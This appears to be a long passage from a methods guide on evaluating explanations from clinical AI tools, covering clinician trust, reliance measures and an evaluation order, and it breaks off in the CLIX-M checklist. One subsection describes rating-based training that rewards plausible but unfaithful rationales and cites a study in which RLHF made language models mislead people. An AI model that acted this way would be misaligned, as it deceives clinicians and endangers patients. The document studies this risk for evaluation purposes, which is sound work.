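In surveys, clinicians usually say that explanations increase their trust. *Artificial intelligence adoption in French cardiovascular care*, a survey of 756 professionals, reports that explainability raised cardiologists' confidence from 64% to 84%. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 79% of 57 acute-care clinicians said that understanding an AI's output increases their trust.

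Clinicians' stated trust also varies with how ill the patient is. In the acute-care survey, 75% of clinicians expressed trust in AI for stable patients on a ward, but only 44% did for critically ill patients in intensive care. An evaluator who showed rationales mostly for stable patients and bare predictions mostly for critically ill ones could mistake this difference for an effect of the rationales, so both conditions need the same mix of cases.

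Explanations appear less important when clinicians weigh them against other reasons to trust a model. In *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six health professionals and surveyed 41. The participants ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as factors in trust, though they still wanted explanations. Cadena-Yanez and colleagues warn that their participants were concentrated in one region of Spain and may have been unusually interested in AI. In *The Challenges of AI Applications in Health Care*, which also used interviews, health professionals treated accuracy and reliability as the main conditions for trust. Hekler and Buettner cite a survey in which more than 90% of physicians wanted information about a system's validation.

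Familiarity with AI is also associated with higher trust. *Perceptions of health care perceptions regarding trust in medical artificial intelligence* found this among Spanish professionals who considered four clinical scenarios. In the French survey, people with formal training had nearly six times the odds of high trust in AI for diagnosis, although the confidence interval ran from 2 to 25. Neither result shows that familiarity causes trust, since people who trust AI are also more likely to use it and seek training.

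Clinicians' survey answers about explainability in general may not predict how they will respond to a particular rationale, such as "because of weekend admission", that they had not seen when they answered.

### Agreement with the clinician's own diagnosis

Chanda and colleagues showed clinicians actual rationales. Their system distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. It looks for features that dermatologists use, such as black dots at the edge of a mole, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. Its rationale names the features it found and outlines them on the image. The rationale is therefore more closely tied to the diagnosis than a heatmap added afterwards would be, although it does not show how the network recognised each feature.

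The 116 participants, nearly all dermatologists, judged about 15 images each in three rounds, at least two weeks apart. Most first made their diagnoses alone. In the second round they saw the AI's diagnosis, and in the third they also saw its reasons.

| | AI's diagnosis only | Diagnosis with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 1 to 10 | 6.72 | 6.95 |
| Clinician agreed with the AI | 77.1% | 79.5% |
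| Clinician's balanced accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% |

The trust averages combine the published figures for confident and uncertain diagnoses. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on melanomas and on moles. Its small increase was not statistically significant.

Chanda and colleagues report that trust rose by 17.5%, but a rise from 6.72 to 6.95 is only about 3.5%. The 17.5% is probably an average of the percentage changes for individual images, which exaggerates increases. If one rating rises from 4 to 8 and another falls from 8 to 4, the changes of +100% and −50% average +25%, even though the average rating is still 6. An evaluator should report the change in points on the scale.

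Some of the 0.23-point rise may also have come from growing familiarity rather than from the reasons, because everyone saw the reasons in the last round, after judging the same images with the AI's help. A control group that saw the diagnoses twice without reasons would have shown how much. The statistical test also treated the 1,714 ratings as independent, although they came from only 116 people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

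Agreement made a much larger difference. Over both rounds, trust averaged 7.55 when the clinician's diagnosis matched the AI's and 4.8 when it did not. That gap of 2.75 points is about twelve times the rise between the rounds. Average trust can be written as:

average trust = share agreed × trust when agreed + share disagreed × trust when disagreed

Agreement increased by 2.4 percentage points when clinicians saw the reasons. If trust within each group had stayed the same, this increase alone would have raised the average by 0.024 × 2.75 = 0.07 points, or more than a quarter of the total rise. Trust could also have caused agreement, because clinicians gave their diagnosis after seeing the AI's, and a clinician who found the system convincing might have changed her diagnosis to match.

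Agreeing with the AI's reasons mattered less to clinicians' trust than agreeing with its diagnosis. Chanda and colleagues compared the features each clinician had chosen in the first round with those in the AI's later explanations. When the clinician and the AI agreed on the diagnosis, trust was slightly higher if their reasons overlapped more, with a correlation of 0.087, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in trust. The correlation was 0.23 for melanomas and −0.1 for moles. The negative correlation may have arisen because many participants rejected the AI's most common reason for diagnosing a mole.

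Clinicians can also use a rationale to confirm what they already think. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that some participants in one of the prescribing studies consulted explanations only to support their initial judgement.

### Interpreting a rise in trust

A clinician often has good reason to trust a prediction more when she agrees with it. Suppose a physician and a model each label 80 of 100 patients correctly as high or low risk, and their errors are unrelated. Both will be right for 64 patients and both wrong for 4, so they agree on 68, and the shared label is right for 94% of those. They disagree on the other 32, where the model is right half the time.

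However, extra trust has little value for the 68 patients on whom the physician and the model agree, because she would have chosen the same label anyway. The model can correct her only on the other 32. If a rationale raises trust from 7 to 8 where they agree and leaves it unchanged where they don't, average trust will rise by 0.68 points without changing any decisions.

Agreement is also weaker evidence when the physician and the model share a source of error. If both rely on the same mistaken diagnosis in an old progress note, they will agree and both be wrong.

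The evaluator can separate these cases by recording each clinician's own prediction before she sees the model's, then reporting trust separately for patients on whom the clinician and the model initially agreed and those on whom they disagreed. To learn more about the effect of the rationale itself, the evaluator can randomly assign clinicians to three groups. One group sees only the prediction, another also sees the model's rationale, and the third sees the prediction with a plausible rationale that someone wrote without consulting the model. If trust rises as much in the third group as in the second, the rise does not depend on the rationale being faithful to the model.

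The evaluator should report each group's trust separately for right and wrong predictions, as with a panel's ratings. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites evidence that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give an AI's advice, without necessarily helping them recognise bad advice.

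## Testing whether clinicians rely on the right predictions

To find out whether clinicians follow a model's right predictions and reject its wrong ones, which trust ratings don't measure, the evaluator has to record each clinician's decision before and after they see a prediction. The cases have to be past patients whose outcomes are already known.

### Deciding twice

1. Select past patients, including many for whom the model's label was wrong.
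2. Have each clinician record her own label or risk estimate from the patient's record.
3. Show her the model's prediction, choosing at random whether to include the rationale.
4. Have her decide again.
5. Compare both decisions with the outcome, separately for right and wrong predictions.

Some clinicians change their minds on a second look even if they learn nothing new, so a control group should decide twice without seeing any prediction.

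The wrong predictions should preferably be the model's own mistakes, because each one comes with the rationale the model displayed. If the evaluator changes a correct prediction to a wrong one, someone has to invent a rationale for it, and clinicians may find its flaws easier or harder to spot than those of a real one.

The wrong predictions can also share a cause, as they did in a 2023 *JAMA* study in which Jabbour and colleagues showed 457 clinicians predictions from deliberately biased models, with and without explanations. The intensive-care unit could show clinicians predictions for weekend patients whose risk its model had overestimated, then test whether those who read "because of weekend admission" learn to discount the model's score for the next weekend patient.

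### Weight of advice

When clinicians give a number, the usual measure of reliance is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a physician estimates a patient's risk of death at 20%, sees that the model predicts 60%, and revises her estimate to 40%. The weight of advice is (40 − 20)/(60 − 20) = 0.5. It would be 0 if she had ignored the model, 1 if she had adopted its estimate, negative if she had moved away from that estimate, and above 1 if she had overshot it.

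The weight of advice becomes erratic when the physician's initial estimate is close to the model's. If she begins at 58%, sees the model's prediction of 60% and settles on 55%, the weight of advice is −1.5, although she changed her estimate by only three points. The evaluator should set a minimum difference between the two initial estimates in advance and leave out cases below it.

A physician who moves halfway towards every prediction has a weight of advice of 0.5 whether the predictions are correct or incorrect. A high average weight therefore shows only that the model influenced her. To learn whether she relied on the correct predictions, the evaluator has to calculate the weight separately for correct and incorrect ones.

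In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) measured the weight of advice for nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar. At each of three stages, the clinicians estimated fetal age for 65 ultrasound images of fetal heads. They worked alone at the first stage, saw a model's estimate at the second, and also saw its explanation at the third. The explanation matched parts of the image to similar parts of earlier scans. The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days alone to 15.7 days with the model's estimate.

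| | Estimate only | Estimate with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Weight of advice | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Clinician's estimate within the model's range | 70% | 73% |
| Appropriate reliance | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm", from 1 to 5 | 3.30 | 3.00 |

None of the differences between the two columns was statistically significant. The effect of the explanations also varied widely between clinicians. With the explanations, six clinicians became more accurate, two of them by 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. One of those four wrote that the explanations made them lose interest in the model's opinion. Age, experience and prior opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit.

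Ten people are too few to show whether explanations help on average. Their published changes in error give a mean improvement of 1.4 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. The weight of advice may also overstate the model's influence. A clinician whose first estimate was far off would probably come closer to the truth on a second attempt, and so closer to an accurate model, even without seeing the model's estimate. The study had no control group to measure this effect.

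Nicolson and colleagues count reliance as appropriate when a clinician moves towards a model estimate that is better than her own, or does not move towards one that is worse. A clinician who always moved towards the model's estimate would therefore score the percentage of images on which the model was better. That percentage was probably high, because the model's average error was only 9.4 days, so a score of 66% or 69% may be no better than following the model every time. An evaluator who uses this measure should also report the score a clinician would get by always following the model.

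The measure suits fetal age better than risk. Fetal age has a true value, but a single patient's outcome cannot show which of two risk estimates deserved more weight.

A different explanation format had a clearer effect on behaviour. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), the 63 surgeons and physicians who gave clinician-friendly formats higher trust scores also made decisions on written cases before and after seeing the advice. Residents' weight of advice, which measures how far they moved toward the advice, was 0.51 with the result alone, 0.59 with a SHAP chart and 0.73 with a chart and a clinical interpretation. For faculty members, it rose from 0.34 to 0.57 and 0.73.

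Trust and reliance did not always rise together. In the surgical departments, the average trust score rose significantly, from 25.1 with the result alone to 30.9 with the clinical interpretation. The weight of advice, which measures reliance, rose from 0.48 to 0.58, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The experiment compared acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, all of which can rise even when the advice is bad. Its results support the claim that a clinical interpretation makes advice more influential, but without separate results for right and wrong recommendations, they do not show that clinicians followed the right advice.

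In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors each prescribed doses of two drugs for 16 patient cases. Seeing an AI's suggested doses changed their prescriptions considerably, but adding a simple explanation, a list of the most important inputs, did not increase the effect. The doctors' opinions of how useful the explanations were did not predict whether the explanations influenced them. Nicolson and colleagues, by contrast, found that clinicians who called the explanations helpful had generally improved. Because these findings conflict, an evaluator cannot rely on such opinions in place of recorded decisions.

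### Switching and resisting

When the decision is a label, such as high or low risk, two rates measure whether clinicians rely on the right predictions. The switching rate is how often clinicians change to the model's label when they were wrong and the model was right. The resisting rate is how often they keep their own label when they were right and the model was wrong.

Suppose a group of physicians labels 100 patients before seeing the model's labels. Both are right in 50 cases and both are wrong in 8. Only the model is right in 30, and only the physicians are right in 12. The physicians therefore start with 62 right labels, and the model has 80. A similar group labels the same patients in the same way, but then sees the model's rationales as well as its labels.

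| | Prediction alone | Prediction with rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a right prediction | 18 of 30 (60%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Resisted a wrong prediction | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Errors corrected minus errors introduced | 18 − 3 = 15 | 24 − 6 = 18 |
| Right labels at the end | 77 | 80 |

The rationale improved the total by three patients, even though the physicians became worse at rejecting wrong predictions. They followed the model more often in general, which helped because the model was right in most of the disagreements.

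At another hospital, where the model suits the patients less well, the physicians might be wrong and the model right in 20 cases, and the physicians right and the model wrong in 22. If the rates stay the same, the prediction alone leads to an average of 12 corrections and 5.5 new errors, a net gain of 6.5. Adding the rationale leads to 16 corrections and 11 new errors, a net gain of 5. The physicians therefore make better decisions here without the rationale, even though its effect on them is the same as before.

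The general formula is:

net gain = (cases where only the model is right × switching rate) − (cases where only the clinician is right × (1 − resisting rate))

With these rates, the rationale helps only if cases where only the model is right outnumber cases where only the clinician is right by more than 1.25 to 1. If an evaluator publishes both rates, other hospitals can do this calculation with their own numbers. They can't do it from the final accuracy alone because, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* points out, the same gain can come from adopting right advice more often or from telling right advice from wrong.

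The physicians who saw the rationale got 80 labels right, the same number they would have got by accepting every prediction. They would have got 92 right if they had switched to every correct prediction and resisted every wrong one. The same article cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

### Explanations on brain scans

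Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, asked 125 participants, both radiologists and less experienced readers, to check 50 head CT scans for bleeding inside the skull. They reviewed every case in three separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction plus annotations on the scan. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, summarises the version since published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Fifty of the participants were radiologists, and the AI's advice was right in 80% of cases.

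Rejecting correct advice did more harm than accepting wrong advice. The annotations made participants less likely to reject correct advice and improved their diagnoses, particularly on difficult cases with a bleed. This is some of the best evidence that a rationale can improve reliance, because participants saw the same cases under all three conditions and some of the advice was wrong.

The finding about which error did more damage depends partly on how many chances participants had to make each one. With 40 right and 10 wrong predictions, a reader who rejects 15% of the right ones and accepts 40% of the wrong ones makes 6 errors from under-reliance and 4 from over-reliance. At the same rates, over-reliance would cause more errors if the AI were wrong in half the cases. Yesil also reports that the odds of a right diagnosis were 1.84 times as high with accurate, annotated advice as with no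 AI, but this figure combines the effect of the prediction with that of the annotations.

Under-reliance appears in other medical tasks too. *Calibrating Reliance* describes simulations in which more than 300 medical professionals made diagnoses from material including knee MRIs, spinal X-rays and ECGs, then saw an AI's advice and decided again. Accuracy rose by only two percentage points, and appropriate reliance was well below 50%. Ignoring good advice was more common than following bad advice.

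Less experienced readers may gain the most from annotations. In the brain-scan study, they were especially likely to rate annotated advice as more useful than a prediction alone. In the X-ray study, also by Gaube, annotations helped only physicians without specialist training in radiology. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, the X-ray study's researchers suggested that internal medicine and emergency physicians might benefit in particular, but called for research on how to avoid blind over-reliance.

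Specialists have gained less in some experiments. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap, but the gain from adding the heatmap was not significant. However, dermatologists in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) were significantly more accurate with explanations than with predictions alone, regardless of their experience. Those explanations, from the group whose melanoma study measured trust, named features that dermatologists look for. Such features may be easier to check than a heatmap.

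### Explanations written by language models

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. One group worked alone. The others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4, its five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left the model's mistakes in. The table gives ranges because they reported cases with right and wrong explanations separately. "Followed" there means the radiologist's diagnosis matched the model's leading one.

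| Advice | Model's leading diagnosis right | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 15 of 20 | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 13 of 20 | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | 91% to 94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Radiologists who saw a ranked list followed far more wrong advice than those who saw the reasoning, which supports this conclusion. But those who saw only a diagnosis followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw the reasoning, so that comparison doesn't support it. The reasoning's benefit over a diagnosis alone seems to have come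 from radiologists following right advice more often.

The advantage may also have come from better advice, because GPT-4 diagnosed one more case correctly when it reasoned step by step. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was right. When they kept only cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, accuracy was 94% with the reasoning and 90% with the diagnosis alone, which was not a significant difference. This stricter comparison discards cases in which the format might have mattered most.

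The radiologists gave only one diagnosis per case, while they could see the advice. A radiologist whose diagnosis matched the model's might have changed her mind, or she might have reached the same diagnosis without the advice, so the study cannot provide switching and resisting rates.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, did collect two decisions per image. (This is a different team from the one that audited models by editing exam questions.) They ran separate experiments with lay people and primary care physicians. Participants saw the AI's prediction and confidence, either alone or with a heatmap, similar images, or an explanation written by GPT-4V. About half made their first decision before seeing the AI's suggestion.

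The 623 lay participants had to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each saw ten right predictions and two wrong ones.

| Change in lay participants' accuracy, in percentage points | AI right | AI wrong | All 12 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

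The written explanations did the most harm when the AI was wrong, but they gave the best overall result because five of every six predictions were right. If lay people responded the same way to a less accurate AI, the written explanations would do worse than the prediction alone once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%.

The 153 physicians named the skin condition in each image without a list of options, which is much harder than choosing from one. Their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, and the AI's suggestions raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong suggestions hardly affected their accuracy, so Xu and colleagues describe physicians as resilient to the AI's errors.

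The experiment could not provide enough evidence for that conclusion. A wrong suggestion can lower a physician's accuracy only if her own diagnosis was right. Around 76 physicians made their own diagnoses before seeing the AI's, and each saw two or three wrong suggestions. If their own diagnoses were right 11.5% of the time, a wrong suggestion could have lowered accuracy in only about 22 cases, or five or six for each type of explanation. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would also have looked resilient, because her accuracy would not have changed.

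The study's measure of deference has a related problem. The study counts participants as deferential if they were wrong on every image that the AI got wrong. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance of getting two such images wrong and a 69% chance of getting three wrong. Most physicians who ignored the AI would therefore count as deferential. The finding that deferential physicians were less accurate to begin with follows partly from this definition.

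HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), a report on the version published in *Nature Medicine*, states that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. In the preprint, the prediction alone raised physicians' accuracy by 25.8 points and the written explanations raised it by 17.7, but the difference between the two was not significant. The one benefit of the written explanations was that physicians who saw them were more confident in their right diagnoses than in their wrong ones (a correlation of 0.49 between confidence and accuracy, against 0.08 without AI).

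Seeing the AI's suggestion first made little difference to final accuracy in either experiment. However, among physicians given written explanations, it increased the share who were deferential by 19 percentage points. The measure is flawed, but the result suggests that a test in which clinicians always decide first could underestimate over-reliance on a ward where the prediction is already on the screen.

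### How many wrong predictions a test needs

The lack of wrong predictions limits most of this evidence. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was right, to keep the study short, and acknowledges that wrong advice could impair participants' performance. Such a study can measure whether people switch to right advice but not whether they resist wrong advice, so any explanation that makes them more compliant will look beneficial.

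| Study | Participants who saw advice | Cases each | Wrong predictions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues, brain scans | 125 clinicians and trainees | 50 | 10 |
| Spitzer and colleagues | 77 radiologists | 20 | 4 to 7 |
| Xu and colleagues | 153 physicians | 12 | 2.5 on average |
| Xu and colleagues | 623 lay people | 12 | 2 |

Even these numbers overstate how much evidence there is about resistance, because a wrong prediction tests resistance only when the clinician was right beforehand. In the invented example, the model was wrong for 20 of 100 patients, and the physicians had first been right about only 12 of them. Resisting 6 of 12 wrong predictions gives a 95% confidence interval from 25% to 75%, and resisting 9 of 12 gives one from 47% to 91%. A difference at least this large would arise about 40% of the time even if the true rates were equal, so the sample is too small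 to confirm the example's drop in resistance.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 75% to 50%, the evaluator needs about 58 relevant cases in each group. If relevant cases make up 12% of all cases, each group has to make about 480 decisions. The number is higher if each clinician contributes many decisions, because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

Adding more wrong predictions reduces that number but can change how clinicians behave. If half the predictions are wrong, clinicians may notice within an hour and start to reject everything, which would make the rationale look better at preventing over-reliance than it is. For a model that is normally wrong 20% of the time, a test with 25% or 30% wrong predictions is a reasonable compromise. The evaluator can then calculate the result for the usual 20% error rate with the net-gain formula, as long as the rates have not shifted.

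Clinicians' resistance could also depend on what they know about the model's record. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026) reports that telling participants an AI's overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but showing them how well it had performed on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. The study had 272 participants, whom the abstract does not describe as clinicians. If the result holds for clinicians, displaying "right for 9 of the last 20 weekend admissions" might protect the Saturday patient better than listing the model's inputs. The evaluator could test this display as another condition.

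### From written cases to the ward

*Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025), a study of prostate cancer diagnosis from MRI scans, notes that very few studies have examined AI assistance in real clinical decisions by experts. Nearly all the results above come from written cases or stored images.

Written cases remove much of what clinicians normally use to catch a model's mistakes. The physicians in Xu and colleagues' experiment saw only a photograph and could not examine the skin or learn the patient's age or history. Nicolson and colleagues' sonographers judged the fetus's age by eye, though they normally take measurements. Clinicians with so little information may rely on the model more than they would at work. But they also have time to read each rationale and know that someone is checking their answers. Yesil points out that interruptions, fatigue and legal liability could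 make both kinds of misplaced reliance worse in an emergency department.

Reliance may also change with use. Nicolson and colleagues measured only first reactions. A clinician who works with a model for months may learn which rationales tend to accompany its errors, or may stop reading the rationales.

A hospital can run the test on its wards if physicians enter their own risk label before the screen displays the model's, and the software shows the rationale for a random half of patients. Inserting false predictions into real care would be unethical, so the hospital would have to wait for the model's natural mistakes. At the rates in the example, it would need nearly 1,000 admissions.

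Treatment can make a correct prediction look wrong. Suppose a physician labels a patient low-risk, changes to high-risk because of the model and starts treatment early, and the patient survives. An evaluator who relies on the recorded outcome would conclude that the physician followed a wrong prediction, even though following it may have saved him. The same problem made asthma look protective in the pneumonia data. On the ward, clinicians who did not treat the patient therefore need to review each disagreement and judge what his risk was when the physician made her decision.

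## Combining the measures in one evaluation and reporting it

A reliance test can require hundreds of decisions by clinicians, whereas a removal test requires only past records and a computer. An evaluator who runs the less demanding tests first can drop bad models and bad rationales before using much of the clinicians' time.

### A working order

| Step | Result that stops the process | What to do next |
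|---|---|---|
| 1. Check accuracy on the hospital's own patients | The model predicts no better than a simple rule or an existing severity score | Reject or retrain the model |
| 2. Test faithfulness | Removing the named inputs lowers the prediction no more than removing random ones | Try another attribution method, or show the prediction alone |
| 3. Compare with marked evidence | Clinicians recognise an influential input as an accident of the data | Repair the model and return to step 1 |
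| 4. Run the rating panel | Raters find a dangerous error | Correct the rationales and return to step 2 |
| 5. Test reliance, with enough wrong predictions | Clinicians decide no better than with the prediction alone | Show the prediction alone |

Accuracy comes first because a good rationale cannot make a poor prediction useful. Rotbei, Matías Soler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the potential of XAI methods in generating clinically meaningful explanations*, trained eight algorithms to tell whether diabetic patients in Spanish emergency departments had high or low blood sugar. The best accuracy was 74% on the dataset with 20 inputs and 70% on the one with five. The same percentages of patients in those datasets had low blood sugar, so labelling every patient "low" would have been equally accurate. One algorithm had learned something, since it detected 44% of the patients with high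 blood sugar, but the researchers did not compare any of the algorithms with a simple rule. They then explained the models with SHAP and other methods and had clinicians review the results, which an evaluator following the order above would not have done.

Faithfulness is measured before any step that involves clinicians, because they cannot see whether a rationale is faithful. For example, an unfaithful rationale that names lactate and arterial pressure would do well in steps 3 and 4.

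Step 3 tests the model more than the rationale. If overlap with the clinicians' marks is low, the evaluator doesn't stop but asks about the inputs in the rationale that the clinicians left unmarked. If a physician explains that weekend admission matters only because of the surgery schedule, the developers need to repair the model, and the evaluator then restarts the evaluation with the new model's accuracy. If the unmarked input is a real signal that also holds in other hospitals, the evaluation can continue.

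The panel comes before the reliance test because two clinicians can rate 50 rationales much faster than a large group can make nearly 1,000 decisions, and the panel may find a mistake that would have spoiled the larger experiment. If the panel accepts swapped rationales as readily as real ones, the evaluator needs better questions or raters before continuing.

The reliance test comes last because it costs the most, but it is the only step that measures whether the rationale improves decisions. The evaluator can collect trust ratings during this test at little extra cost. The evaluator should not stop the evaluation because of a trust rating, since a fall in trust is a good result when the prediction is wrong.

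### Choosing a minimum for each measure

Any fixed minimum can be misleading, since rationale B's comprehensiveness of 0.30 was no better than that of random inputs. Setting each minimum relative to a comparison from the same test is safer.

| Measure | Tempting minimum | Better minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.30 | Higher than for random inputs, by more than chance could explain |
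| Overlap with marked evidence | An F1 of 0.80 | None, but clinicians must account for every influential input they did not mark |
| Panel's average rating | 4 out of 5 | Clearly higher for real rationales than for swapped ones |
| Agreement between raters | 90% | A kappa well above 0, on a sample with enough bad rationales |
| Stated trust | 7 out of 10 | None, but report it separately for right and wrong predictions |
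| Net gain from reliance | Above 0 | Above the net gain from the prediction alone |

Some organisations publish fixed thresholds. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, from a US coalition on health AI, suggests that at least 90% of a tool's output should agree with specialty guidelines, that users should be able to verify 100% of its citations, and that fewer than 5% of outputs with references should contain invented content. If a hospital applied the 100% rule to quotations, both language models in Shen's audit would fail, because some of their quotations did not appear in the source. These thresholds make sense for written advice, but a rationale can meet all of them without having influenced the prediction. CHAI sets no threshold for clinicians' ratings of helpfulness and harm, or for how often they override advice because it seems unsafe.

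The evaluator should write down the minimums before seeing any results. Otherwise, a team that has spent a year on a tool may decide that a weak result was good enough. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends checkpoints with measurable criteria at each round of development. The evaluator should also confirm the chosen attribution method on new patients. If ten methods were all no better than random, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one passed a test at the 5% significance level.

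### Steps that a low-risk tool can skip

The risk depends on what happens when someone follows a wrong prediction. Suppose a clinic uses a model to decide which patients to phone with appointment reminders. A wrong prediction leads to one unnecessary call or one missed appointment, so the clinic can skip the panel and the reliance test. One clinician can look through the most influential inputs instead of marking evidence in records. The clinic should still check accuracy and faithfulness, because both checks take little effort and a misleading rationale could lead it to miss a fault, such as the model never selecting patients from one neighbourhood.

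If only developers see the rationales, they can also skip the panel and the reliance test, but they need faithful rationales to find the model's faults. The intensive-care model should go through every step, because a wrong prediction could change a dying patient's treatment.

The evaluator should repeat at least the first two steps after each update to the model. In *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Abbas, Jeong and Lee (2025) propose, as a prediction for others to test, that faithfulness declines before accuracy when the patient population changes. If so, regular removal tests could give early warning of a failing model.

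### Why a single score misleads

A hospital comparing several models may want to combine all the measures into one number. Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut (2026), in *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data*, do this for tabular foundation models, which developers train on many tables of data so that users can apply them to new tables with little further training. They score each model from 0 to 10 on 25 submetrics, multiply each score by a weight and add the results. Four of the submetrics make up interpretability:

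interpretability = 5 × clarity of the important inputs + 4 × transparency of the model + 5 × consistency of explanations + 5 × quality of explanations for individual patients

The maximum is 190. The clarity submetric covers both whether the model identifies the inputs that drove a prediction and whether those inputs match experts' expectations. It therefore mixes faithfulness with plausibility. If weekend admission drove a prediction, a rationale that named it would do well on faithfulness and badly on plausibility.

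Lotfian Delouee and colleagues did not measure any of the four interpretability submetrics. They started each score at 10 and subtracted 1 if they found no documented explanation tools. Because all four scores depend on that one property, a model's interpretability total can only be 171 or 190, and changing the weights would not change which models score higher on interpretability. Seven of the eight models they ranked got 171. SAINT got 190 because its developers describe its attention mechanism as interpretable, although attention weights may not reflect how a model reaches its predictions. The 19-point difference had little effect on an overall score of up to 1,020, and SAINT came sixth in the ranking for iron-deficiency screening. The researchers warn that these scores are estimates and cannot replace measurement, which they leave to future work.

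Measuring each property would improve the scores, but adding the scores up could still hide a failure. Suppose the intensive-care unit tests the two attribution methods that produced rationales A and B and converts each result to a score from 0 to 10.

| | Weight | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| Overlap with marked evidence | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Panel's rating | 5 | 5 | 9 |
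| Stated trust | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Weighted total, out of 190 | | 110 | 131 |

Method B gets the higher total even though its rationales are hardly more faithful than random ones. Overlap, panel ratings and trust all tend to rise when a rationale matches what clinicians expect, so the total counts plausibility three times. The ranking also depends on the weight chosen for faithfulness. If the unit raised it from 5 to 8, method A would score 137 and method B 134.

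If the unit instead requires a faithfulness score of at least 5, method B fails regardless of its other scores. The evaluator keeps method A and, because its overlap is low, asks about weekend admission. A weighted total is easier to defend for choosing between methods that have met every minimum, as long as the evaluator also publishes the separate scores.

### When ratings become a training target

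Developers can also use clinicians' ratings to train a language model. The model writes several rationales for each patient, clinicians rate them, and training makes rationales like the highly rated ones more likely. Because the clinicians can rate only what they read, the training rewards rationales that sound right, whether or not they reflect what drove the prediction.

Suppose a model's predictions rely mainly on the day of admission. For half of its weekend patients, the rationale is the weekend admission, and for the other half it is lactate and arterial pressure. Clinicians rate the first rationale 2 out of 5 and the second 5, so the average is 3.5. After further training, the model gives the weekend rationale for only 5% of these patients, and the average rises to 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 5 = 4.85. The predictions have not changed, but 95% of the rationales now omit the main reason for them.

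Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found direct evidence of a similar effect outside medicine. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they trained language models on human approval. The models did not get better at answering reading questions or writing programs, but people became more likely to accept their wrong answers. The experiment did not measure whether the models' reasons were faithful.

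In a related clinical case, the highlights from Cheng and colleagues' network overlapped more with coders' marks after the network was trained on such marks. But the coders marked evidence instead of rating rationales, and higher overlap doesn't show whether the highlights became more or less faithful. A direct clinical test would measure faithfulness before and after training on clinicians' ratings. Any developer who trains on ratings can run this test, and should use different clinicians and patients for the final panel than for training.

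### The CLIX-M checklist

Reporting guidelines list what researchers should include in an article so that readers can judge the work. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, propose 14 items for studies of clinical tools that explain their predictions. ("XAI" stands for explainable AI.)

| Item | What to report | Suggested measure |
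|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | Why the tool gives explanations | None |
| 2. Domain relevance | Whether the reasons are relevant to the clinical task | Four-point rating, or hit rate for images |
| 3. Coherence | Whether they fit medical knowledge | Four-point rating |
| 4. Actionability | Whether they help clinicians decide what to do | Four-point rating |
| 5. Correctness | How often they match a known right answer | Share correct, or overlap for images |
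| 6. Confidence | How certain the explanations are | Variation across resampled data or retrained models |
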